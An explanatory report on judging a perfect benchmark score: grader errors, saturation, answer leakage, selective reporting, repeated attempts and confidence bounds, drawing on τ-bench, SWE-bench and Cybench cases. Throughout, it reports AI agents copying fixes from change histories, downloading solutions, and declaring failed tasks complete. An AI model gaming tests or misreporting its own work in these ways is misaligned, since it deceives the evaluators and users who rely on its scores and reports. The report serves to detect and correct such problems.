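# When a perfect benchmark score reflects a weak test: how to check a reported 1.0

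## What a perfect score means and how it can arise

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers, companies and governments use benchmarks to measure what AI systems can do. Some consist of exam questions. Others test agents, which are systems that use software tools as well as write text, on jobs such as repairing a program or changing an airline booking. The result is usually the share of tasks the system passed, given as a number between 0 and 1. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes such tests as a common measurement instrument that is useful when time, expertise or money is short, but adds that they cannot meet every evaluation objective. A score of 1.0 means the system passed every task, but it is hard to interpret because several different situations can produce it.

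### From the prompt to a recorded pass

A task is one question or job in the benchmark, and the grader is whatever decides whether the system passed it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code, language models and people. Code is fast and cheap, but it tends to reject valid answers in an unexpected form. A language model handles open-ended work better, but someone has to calibrate it against human judgement. People are the best judges, but they are slow and expensive.

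τ-bench is a widely used benchmark that tests AI agents on customer service, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes how its tasks work. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a pair of shoes. The benchmark software loads a database of customers, products and orders, and gives the agent the shop's written policy and tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds. A second language model plays the customer. The agent asks who the customer is, finds the order, checks the policy and issues the refund. The grader then compares the database with the task's target state, which specifies the refund, its amount and the account it goes to. The software records a 1 if the two match and a 0 if they don't, and the score is the average of these results.

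The comparison is meant to catch real mistakes. Log reviews in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found a τ-bench airline run in which the agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method, although the customer's budget was $1,000.

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which a developer announces that its customer-service agent passed all 200 tasks in a benchmark. The published cases discussed alongside it are real.

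### What the grader contributes to the score

A grader can accept work that does not do the task (a false pass) or reject work that does (a false fail). Anthropic mentions a false fail on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the grader marked its answer wrong.

Let p be the true success rate, the share of tasks that the system really did. Let a be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong work that the grader accepts, and b the false-fail rate, the share of correct work that it rejects. Passes come from correct work that survived the grader and from wrong work that slipped through, so the score s is

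s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the formula the classical misclassification relationship and uses Rogan and Gladen's (1978) method of solving it for the true rate.

With 200 tasks, p = 0.6, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the system does 120 tasks correctly and 80 incorrectly. The grader wrongly rejects 12 of the correct ones, leaving 108 passes, and wrongly accepts 24 of the incorrect ones. The total is 132 passes, so s = 0.66. The grader made 36 mistakes, but the score is only six percentage points too high because the 12 wrong rejections offset half of the 24 wrong acceptances.

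The error rates in that case come from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which uses them to show how the direction of the bias changes with a system's true success rate. With these rates, the score is too high for any system whose true success rate is below 0.75 and too low for any system above it. A flawless system would average 0.9, so a grader that makes ordinary errors in both directions gives even perfect work a 1.0 only by luck.

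At the top of the scale it is easier to work with the missing part of the score. Rearranging the equation gives

1 − s = pb + (1 − p)(1 − a).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so if s = 1, both are zero. This means the grader rejected no correct work, and either all the work was correct (p = 1) or the grader accepted all the wrong work in the run (a = 1). If ten of the 200 tasks in the invented example went wrong, the grader passed all ten. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge that calls everything correct, which makes the score 1 whatever the system did.

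Graders mostly do not miss errors at random. If a grader missed 30% of wrong work at random, the chance of it passing all of ten bad tasks would be about six in a million. But a check that never looks at the refund amount will miss every wrong amount. The score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the agent made no errors or the grader could not detect them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on model judges for agents that handle transactions, similarly concludes that when such a judge reports no failures, nobody can put a limit on the true failure rate without independent data from people.

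### Five explanations of a 1.0

The simplest explanation for a perfect score is that the system can do the task. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, points out that when the best systems have no room left to improve on a valid benchmark, the task can count as solved. Some tests are meant to be passed. Anthropic, for example, recommends that developers keep a set of tasks their agent already handles, expect nearly 100% on it, and treat a drop as a sign that something broke.

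The tasks may also have been too easy. When scores are close to the maximum, a test can no longer separate the systems it measures, which is called a ceiling effect. For example, a times-table quiz will not show which of two engineers is the better mathematician. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its best systems score near the maximum and cannot be told apart statistically, and nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied were saturated. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, many of the benchmarks first used to compare Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to their maximum, which obscured the fact that the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing software exploits.

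A lenient grader accepts work that is wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix reported bugs in public Python projects, and software tests check each fix. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) examined verdicts from strengthened tests in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* and found that those tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's fixes that had passed the original tests. A mismatched grader may be strict enough but check the wrong thing. For example, a grader that only compares databases will not detect the error when an agent leaves the database correct but misstates the refund rules to the customer. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) therefore scores τ-bench runs separately on what the agent did and on what it said about the policy.

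A system can get access to the answers before or during a test. If it saw the tasks or their solutions in training, this is called contamination. During a test, an agent with a web browser or a file system may come across them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a task's answer in a public copy of the benchmark, and that GPT-4.1 found one in the summary of a research paper. Neither used what it found, so these cases show that the answers were accessible, not that they raised a score. Anthropic did see Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the change history left by earlier attempts.

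Selective reporting can produce a perfect score even when the benchmark is sound. A developer can leave out tasks, publish the best of several runs, or choose a generous counting rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple questions grouped in families of four. The top five models scored 100% when one correct answer was enough to pass a family, but averaged 85.8% when all four had to be correct.

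Each explanation implies a different outcome for the 1.0 under further testing. The table assumes that only one explanation applies.

| Explanation | Stricter grader, same work | New tasks, same skill and difficulty | Weaker systems, same tasks | Full rerun, every attempt counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery | Score holds | Score holds | Clearly lower | Score holds |
| Easy tasks | Score holds | Score holds, but falls on harder tasks | Also near 1.0 | Score holds |
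| Lenient or mismatched grader | Score falls | Score falls once a sound grader marks them | Higher than their work deserves | Score holds |
| Access to the answers | Score holds if the answers were right | Score falls | Lower, unless they had access too | Score holds while access remains |
| Selective reporting | Score holds for the attempts counted | Score falls if every attempt counts | Depends on how their developers counted | Score falls |

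In practice, a perfect score can have more than one explanation. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a 1.0 in the system card (the developer's own test report) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved every challenge it was given from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 puzzles, citing infrastructure limits, so the score doesn't cover the full benchmark. It had also found grading errors that marked successful submissions as wrong, and it said the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the strongest models. The model's ability was probably real, but the test had become too easy to measure its extent.

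### Valid tasks and valid verdicts

The equation identifies only one of the five explanations, the faulty grader. An agent that copied every answer has p = 1, just like an agent that worked them all out. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates these problems using two conditions, which are the basis of its checklist for benchmark makers.

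A task has task validity when a system can pass it if and only if the system has the ability being tested. Some of τ-bench's airline tasks lack this validity because they are deliberately impossible. The customer asks to change a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change, so the correct result is an unchanged database. A program that does nothing produces the same result, and Zhu and colleagues found that such a program passed 38% of the airline tasks.

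Outcome validity holds when the grader returns "pass" if and only if the system did the task, which means a and b in the equation are both zero. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, Daniel Kang, one of the researchers behind the checklist, describes how WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, fails this condition. It relies partly on a language model for grading, and that model made mistakes on problems as simple as whether 45 + 8 equals 63.

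A task is not valid if the agent can access the answers. Zhu and colleagues showed that poor isolation in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, allowed an agent to score 100% without completing any of the jobs. Easy tasks may meet both conditions, but a perfect score on them shows only modest skill. Selective reporting is a separate problem, because it concerns which results the developer reports after grading.

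Validity also depends on which system takes the test. Schmon, in *Measuring the Ruler*, argues that the same benchmark can support different conclusions about systems with different optimisation histories, so a score near the ceiling is evidence about whether the benchmark still measures the ability in question. That seems right, and it explains why a benchmark's good record does not make every new 1.0 valid. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that a score of 82% does not establish 82% of the intended ability until someone has checked that the grading captures that ability. A score of 100% needs the same check before it can establish the full ability.

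### Two meanings of "self-reported"

People use "self-reported" in two senses. In the first, a developer publishes a score for its own system and no outside party has run the test. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026), a chart of results for Claude Mythos Preview, includes the usual warning that Anthropic ran its model in its own test software and that the rival figures came from each vendor's published materials, without independent verification. Such a score may be accurate, but the developer chose the set-up and decided what to publish.

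The other meaning is that an agent has declared its own work done, which is poor evidence that the work is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 graded τ²-bench runs, of which 1,730 had failed. In 36% of the failures, the agent presented the job as a success. The rate was 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail but only 3% in telecom, so the rate depends heavily on the kind of work. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) compared ways of deciding whether an agent had finished. Taking the agent's word produced 21 false completions in 56 runs, while checking the actual state when the agent reported produced one. In six of the 21, the agent had checked, found nothing in place, and still reported the job done.

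A sound benchmark does not base its score on whether the agent says it finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) explains that τ²-bench checks the state of the database or environment and, for some tasks, a required hand-off, regardless of what the agent says. If a grader instead accepts the agent's closing message as proof, the published score partly reflects the agent's assessment of its own work, and 200 passes out of 200 may mean only that the agent said it was done every time.

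### The order of the checks

The checks are ordered roughly by how much effort they take. Anyone can start with the published claim, asking who ran the test and what they counted, and then work out the strongest conclusion the score could support. Testing the grader requires access to it. Regrading answers that passed, reading transcripts and writing new questions take people's time, and repairing the grader and scoring again usually takes the most work.

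## Check who ran the test and what was counted

The easiest check is to read the published claim and its small print. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, recommends asking for the benchmark version and the number of samples, tokens and tool calls behind a result. Whoever ran the test has this information, so a reader can ask for anything that is missing. In the invented example, the developer has published only the result, 200 passes out of 200, so the reader would have to ask for almost everything else.

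### Who ran the test

Outside tests are uncommon in developers' own reports. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, sampled 40 technical reports on language models and found that only eight included any evaluation by a third party. Twenty-two took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, so a chart may put rivals side by side that took the test under different conditions. (Language models did the counting for this study and nobody has checked it by hand, so the numbers are approximate.)

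A developer that runs its own test can adjust the prompt and tools until the system passes everything. It may also use its own model as the grader.

However, when Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own runs of the same models, most matched closely and systematic overestimation was rare. But developers have many more settings to choose in a test of agents than in a multiple-choice exam like GPQA.

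Some publishers show where a score came from; the SWE-bench leaderboard, for example, marks the runs that its own team performed or checked. But outside evaluators can also hide some or all of the evaluation process, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of such private evaluators. The remaining questions therefore apply to outside scores too.

### Which tasks count

Several sets of tasks can share one name. Morph (2026), a software vendor, listed three scores that could each be mistaken for the best result on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5.5 had 89.9% in a table of vendors' own figures. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led the standardised tests run by Scale AI, the benchmark's publisher, with 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on a private set. Both the models and the tests differ, so none of these scores means much unless readers know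 who ran the test and which tasks it used.

A developer can also leave tasks out. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of them and Epoch itself uses 484. A system that passed all 477 but failed the other 23 would score 100% on the smaller set and 95.4% on the full one. Developers can have ordinary reasons for leaving tasks out, such as software that will not run on their machines or the infrastructure limits that Anthropic cited for Cybench.

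Discarding runs can also inflate a score. If a system passes 90 tasks out of 100 and times out on the other 10, it scores 0.9 when timeouts count as failures and 1.0 when the developer discards them. Discarding a run is reasonable if the test computer crashed, but not if the system was too slow or got stuck. The developer should set the rule for discarding runs before seeing the results and apply it to passes and failures alike.

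### Tools, time limits and internet access

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. The Decoder reports that, in an analysis by Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It is fair for a developer to use a good scaffold, but the score then measures the model and scaffold together, and a customer who gets only the model may see worse results.

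A longer time limit can turn timeouts into passes. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, reports that OpenBlock changed the time limits in its first submission. The company said it had not known this counted as cheating, and resubmitted.

Internet access matters most when the answers are online. Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have since fixed, so an agent may be able to find the fix on the web or in the project's change history. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports how scores changed when Cursor, which makes coding software, blocked access to both sources on SWE-bench Pro. The score for Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

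The result is more credible because Cursor's own model lost the most, although Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompts. He does not want every test to cut off the internet, since looking things up can be part of the job. A reader therefore needs to know whether the test behind a score allowed internet access.

### How many attempts each task gets

Suppose that the agent in the invented example passes each task 60% of the time. With one attempt per task, it would score about 0.6. Now suppose that the developer allows eight independent attempts and counts the task as passed if any of them succeeds. The agent fails a task only if all eight attempts fail, so it passes with probability

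1 − 0.4^8 = 0.9993.

If a task counts as passed when at least one of eight attempts succeeds, an agent that fails four attempts in ten has a chance of (1 − 0.4^8)^200, or about 0.88, of passing all 200 tasks. The table shows how quickly a perfect score becomes likely, and what the same agent would score if every attempt had to succeed.

| Attempts per task | Average score if any pass counts | Chance of 200 out of 200 if any pass counts | Average score if every attempt must pass |
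|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | Practically zero | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.84 | Practically zero | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.974 | 0.006 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.996 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.9993 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The calculation assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent and that the attempts are independent. If the agent could always do 120 of the tasks and never the other 80, it would score 0.6 however often it tried. Real agents fall between these extremes. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 30% of the time on the other half also averages 0.6 on single attempts. Eight attempts per task would raise its score to about 0.97, but its chance of a perfect score would be only about 0.3%. With the developer's single-attempt success rate for each task, a reader could estimate how likely a perfect score was.

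Counting any pass can be the right rule for some purposes. If a hacker needs to break into a system only once, one success in eight attempts is enough. A customer-service agent gets one chance with each customer, so the single-attempt score matters. Other jobs need success every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the leading model on Humanity's First Exam scored 92.4% by that stricter rule.

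Making several attempts is also legitimate when the system picks one before grading. IBM Research's *IBM’s software engineering agent tops the Multi-SWE-bench leaderboard for Java* describes an agent that writes several candidate fixes. One language model scores them and keeps the best five, and another chooses the one to submit. A user could run the same procedure on a new bug without knowing the correct fix. If the developer instead uses the benchmark's grader to choose, the result is the any-pass score, and a user with a new bug has no such grader.

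### Publishing only the best result

A developer can also run the whole benchmark several times and publish the best run. For a mediocre system with a 60% success rate on 200 tasks, this raises the score only a little, to an average of about 0.65 for the best of eight runs. For a system that is already close to perfect, it makes a score of 1.0 much more likely. A system that passes each task 99% of the time has a 13% chance of a perfect run, but a 68% chance of at least one perfect run in eight. The published 1.0 would exaggerate the system's ability only slightly, but it would hide that the system still makes mistakes.

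Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can explain the whole difference, but a company that publishes only the higher rating still benefits from the difference. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

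Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their paper inconsistently reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another, so the real submissions are better evidence. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena ratings have no maximum, so nobody can score 1.0 there, but developers can select results in the same way on any benchmark that lets them keep results private.

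### Whether the outputs are public

Published outputs let other people find problems that the developer missed. IQuestLab first reported that its coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. It also published the transcripts, and outside readers found that the model had been looking up fixes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that the model copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' change histories.

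According to aicybr's review, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, IQuestLab had used outdated copies of the test environment that left later changes to the code readable. The lab repeated the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report*. IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1* page provides the evaluation code and full transcripts for that result.

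The model originally passed 407 of 500 tasks, but it copied the answers to about 100 of those. Counting all the copied answers as failures would have left a score of about 61%. In the new run, without access to the answers, the model passed 381 tasks, or about 76%, so it could probably solve most of the problems whose answers it had looked up. A copied answer is worthless as evidence that the model can solve a task, but it doesn't prove that the model would have failed, so a new run without access gives a better estimate than subtracting the copied answers.

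In 2026, Terminal-Bench began requiring submitters to its 2.0 leaderboard to provide a transcript of every attempt that passed. A language model checks all the transcripts. If the agent found the solution on the internet, the attempt scores 0. If the developer altered the benchmark to help its agent or gave the agent information about specific tasks, Terminal-Bench removes the whole submission immediately.

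The organisers published the cases behind the change. After its earlier trouble with time limits, OpenBlock had hidden encrypted solutions inside its agent's program, and it later apologised. QuantFlow had uploaded each task's test files along with its agent, which it called an accident. ForgeCode's agent had repeatedly downloaded solutions and put them in its own instruction file, so the organisers rescored those attempts to 0. Any of these could push a score towards 1.0, and a reader could not detect them from the score alone. Transcripts of successful attempts do not show how many other attempts the developer made, so a reader also needs the total number of attempts.

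### When an outside score differs from the developer's

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, tested several models on SWE-Bench Pro with the same simple scaffold. It also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, the company's own coding agent, to try to reproduce OpenAI's figures. The table gives results from CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* and from an older comparison by Epoch AI on the hardest part of GPQA.

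| Model and benchmark | Developer's score | Outside score | Known or likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SWE-Bench Pro | 57.7% | 50.5% in the simple scaffold, 54.7% in Codex | The scaffold explains more than half of the gap |
| GPT-5.4 nano, SWE-Bench Pro | 52.4% | 37.4% in the simple scaffold, 52.1% in Codex | The scaffold explains nearly all of it |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-Bench Pro | 53.4% | 56.7% in the simple scaffold | Different set-up; the outside score is higher |
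| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), GPQA Diamond | 65% | 55%, the average of 16 runs | Probably different settings; developers often do not publish the prompt |

CAIS had also blocked access to GitHub and the projects' later history, which may account for some of GPT-5.4's remaining three-point gap.

Differences can also come from the choice of tests. According to figures from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its V4 model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used a set of benchmarks that included non-public ones and found V4 closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The gap suggests that the tests in DeepSeek's announcement favoured its model, or that the model's skills carried over poorly to unfamiliar tests, but it does not show that any of DeepSeek's scores was false.

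Developers can reasonably object to outside scores because they know best which prompts, tools and settings bring out their system's full performance. An outsider who gets these wrong will underestimate the system. GPT-5.4 nano gained almost 15 points when CAIS moved it to the software OpenAI had built for it. Epoch AI has had the same problem with its own tests. According to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), many models' scores on SWE-bench Verified rose after Epoch AI improved its set-up in 2026, even though the models had not changed.

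Near the top of the scale, small faults can make an outside score differ from the developer's. Four broken connections in 200 tasks would turn a deserved 1.0 into 0.98. A lower outside score is therefore a reason to compare the set-ups and look at the failed tasks, but it does not by itself refute the claim. The most useful outside test runs the system in both the developer's set-up and a standard one and publishes both scores, as CAIS did for GPT-5.4.

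## Work out what a score at the ceiling can show

Because a benchmark has a limited number of tasks, a system that scores 1.0 may still fail on others of the same kind. A reader can work out how often it might fail mainly from the number of tasks it was tested on, without access to the system or the grader.

### The error bar at 1.0

Error bars on benchmark scores usually come from the standard error, which measures how much a score would vary from one sample of tasks to another. For tasks marked pass or fail, Miller (2024) gives the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* as

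standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n),

where s is the score and n is the number of tasks. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. A system that passes 180 of 200 tasks has a standard error of 0.021, so its interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.94.

The formula is unreliable near the top of the scale. For 198 passes out of 200, the interval runs from 0.976 to 1.004, although a score cannot exceed 1. The formula estimates variation from the results themselves, so for 200 passes out of 200, 1 − s and the standard error are both zero. The interval then shrinks to a single point, as if the system could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, call this "clearly not right". The intervals are also less reliable than stated on small tests in general. In the paper's simulations with 100 tasks per test, the 95% intervals contained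 the true success rate only 92.5% of the time.

A better method is to ask how low the true success rate could be before a perfect score became implausible. If a system passes each task with probability p, independently of the others, it passes all n tasks with probability p^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 0.05^(1/n).

A system with any lower success rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score, so this value is the exact one-sided 95% lower bound. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the equivalent limit in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The lower bound is 0.905 for 30 tasks and 0.985 for 200. The developer in the invented example can therefore rule out a failure rate of 2%, but not 1%.

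The "rule of three" is a shortcut for the same calculation. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the failure rate is below about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use it when a side effect never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it back to 1975 in the medical literature.

| Tasks, all passed | Exact lower bound on the success rate | Bound from the rule of three | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
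|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.861 | 0.850 | 1 in 7 |
| 30 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 1 in 34 |
| 200 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 1 in 67 |
| 500 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 1 in 167 |
| 3,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For 200 passes out of 200, the choice hardly matters, since all three methods give a two-sided 95% interval with a lower end of about 0.98.

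CAISI separates a system's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The agent's score on the 200 tasks is known. The 0.985 bound applies to the wider universe, including tasks the agent has not yet seen, provided that the 200 tasks are a fair sample of that universe. If the benchmark's makers left out angry customers or unusual refunds, the bound does not cover them.

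### Related tasks and lenient graders

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage, and a system that can do one task in a group can probably do the others. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the correlation between results in the same group. If results within a group always agree, the group counts as a single observation.

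The correction can be large. MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model on it was 1.88 times the ordinary one. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the ratio was 3.05.

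But at a score of 1.0, the clustered formula also gives zero, because no result differs from the average. A reader has to estimate the effective number of tasks another way, such as from the results of weaker systems or from how the makers wrote the tasks. If 200 tasks were 40 situations with five variations each, the lower bound would be between 0.928 (counting only the situations) and 0.985 (counting every task).

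Claude Mythos Preview's perfect Cybench score comes from 350 successes, ten on each of 35 puzzles. The repeated attempts are good evidence that the model can solve those 35 puzzles reliably, but they add little about others. For new puzzles of the same kind, the lower bound on its success rate is 0.918, compared with 0.991 if the successes had been on 350 independent tasks.

All of these bounds assume the grader is perfect. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they studied for how long. The formula accounts only for the number of patients, or here the number of tasks.

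A lenient grader weakens the bound by an amount that follows from the earlier equation, 1 − s = pb + (1 − p)(1 − a), where a is the share of wrong work that the grader accepts. If s now stands for the long-run pass rate, the rule of three says that 1 − s is below about 3/n. Since pb cannot be negative, the true failure rate is below about

3 / (n(1 − a)).

With 200 tasks and a perfect grader, the limit is 1.5%. It rises to 3% if the grader accepts 50% of wrong answers and to 15% if it accepts 90%. If the grader accepts everything, there is no limit. The false-pass rate therefore matters as much as the number of tasks, but someone has to measure it by regrading answers.

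### When a perfect score casts doubt on the grader

A perfect score is also evidence about the grader. Suppose a reader of the invented claim starts with a 5% suspicion that the grader passes everything it receives, and otherwise believes that it is sound. A grader that passes everything is certain to produce 200 out of 200. With a sound grader, an agent whose true success rate is 0.98 would normally fail about four tasks, and it has only a 0.98^200 = 0.0176 chance of failing none. Bayes' rule weighs each explanation by how well it predicted the result, so the probability of the bad grader is now

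0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0176) = 0.75.

The suspicion has risen from 5% to 75%. If the agent's true success rate is 0.99, the same calculation gives only 28%, and at 0.999 it gives 6%, barely above the initial 5%. The table also gives results for two other starting suspicions.

| True success rate | Chance of 200 out of 200 with a sound grader | Suspicion after the score, starting from 1% | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
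|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.00004 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 0.98 | 0.018 | 36% | 75% | 93% |
| 0.99 | 0.134 | 7% | 28% | 65% |
| 0.999 | 0.819 | 1.2% | 6% | 23% |

A perfect score is therefore more suspicious when the system is unlikely to be that capable. If an agent does almost flawless work elsewhere, a 1.0 on simple refunds is unremarkable. If comparable agents fail one task in 20, the same score almost certainly has a cause other than ability. That cause could be a grader that passes everything, but copied answers would explain the score equally well.

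In practice, nobody knows the agent's true success rate beforehand. Suppose a reader initially thinks that rates of 98%, 99% and 99.9% are equally likely. After seeing a perfect score, the reader should put the probability that the grader is faulty at 14%, and the probability that the agent succeeds 99.9% of the time should rise from 33% to 77%. The score makes both a faulty grader and a 99.9% agent more likely, and makes it less likely that a sound grader marked an agent with a 98% or 99% success rate.

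Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse this kind of reasoning in *Too good to be true*. One of their examples is a police line-up in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In 1% of line-ups, the procedure is biased, and each witness picks the suspect with 90% probability whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. Beyond a certain point, each additional witness who agrees makes guilt less likely, because unanimity among so many suggests a biased line-up. They also cite a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if all the judges condemned him to death.

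On a benchmark, too, a longer perfect record can strengthen the suspicion that the grader passes everything. If that suspicion starts at 5% and the agent's true success rate is 0.98, it grows to 13% after 50 straight passes, 28% after 100, 75% after 200 and 99% after 400. One correctly recorded failure would rule out such a grader, so in that respect 199 out of 200 is more reassuring than 200 out of 200.

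The example assumes that a weak grader accepts everything. Few graders do, and a partly lenient one is harder to detect from the score. If a grader accepts half of all wrong work at random, a perfect score from the 0.98 agent is about eight times as likely as with a sound grader, compared with 57 times for a grader that accepts everything. The example also assumes that a sound grader never rejects correct work. If the answer key contains errors, honest work is even less likely to earn 200 out of 200.

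### Tasks that everyone passes

The ceiling effect starts with individual tasks that every system passes. Suppose ten systems attempt a task. If five pass, the task separates each of them from each of the five that fail, which gives 25 separated pairs. If nine pass, it separates nine pairs, and if all ten pass, it separates none. In general, the number of separated pairs is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is now the share of systems that pass. It is largest when half pass and zero when all or none do.

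Item response theory, a statistical theory of educational tests, applies the same idea to a single system. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) use it in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. In their model, the probability that a system passes a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − d))),

where θ is the system's ability, d is the task's difficulty and k is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of a pass rises with ability. The information that the task provides about the system's ability is

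I = k²p(1 − p).

More information means a more precise estimate of ability. A task provides the most information, k²/4, when its difficulty equals the system's ability and the system has an even chance of passing. At a 99% chance of passing, a task with the same discrimination provides only about one twenty-fifth as much, so 200 such tasks measure ability about as precisely as eight tasks whose difficulty equals the system's ability.

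In this model, higher ability always makes a perfect score more likely, so the ability estimate that best fits a perfect score is infinite. The results therefore put a lower limit on the system's ability but no upper limit. Two systems that both score 200 out of 200 might differ greatly on harder tasks.

The useful tasks change as systems improve. In a simulation by Hofmann and colleagues, the most informative questions on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, shifted from very easy to very difficult as a model progressed through training. Their method gives each model the questions most informative at its estimated ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it produced more valid and stable results than a random selection with fifty times as many questions. But the method is limited to existing questions, so it cannot measure a system that passes the hardest of them.

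*Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) applied a similar model to 12 language models on 11 benchmarks, and found that many of the benchmarks were not difficult enough for the strongest models. In *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) reanalysed 29,309 of the questions. At the strongest model's ability, 88% of them provided almost no information, compared with 44% at the median ability. The 88% figure treats each question's estimated difficulty as exact, and allowing for uncertainty in those estimates reduced it to 6.5%. Some of the models date from 2023, so these figures don't describe current systems. The direction of the effect agrees with the theory, but its size is uncertain.

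### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

In their study of 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation. The top models' scores are statistically alike in both cases, but they are near the ceiling in saturation and could still improve in stagnation. A new kind of model can end stagnation, and they give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example.

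They turned this into an index using the scores of the best model, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅. The calculation first finds the standard error of the gap between them,

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m),

where m is the effective number of tasks, which they set to the square root of the real number. It then divides the gap by this error to get R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE. The saturation index is

S = exp(−R²).

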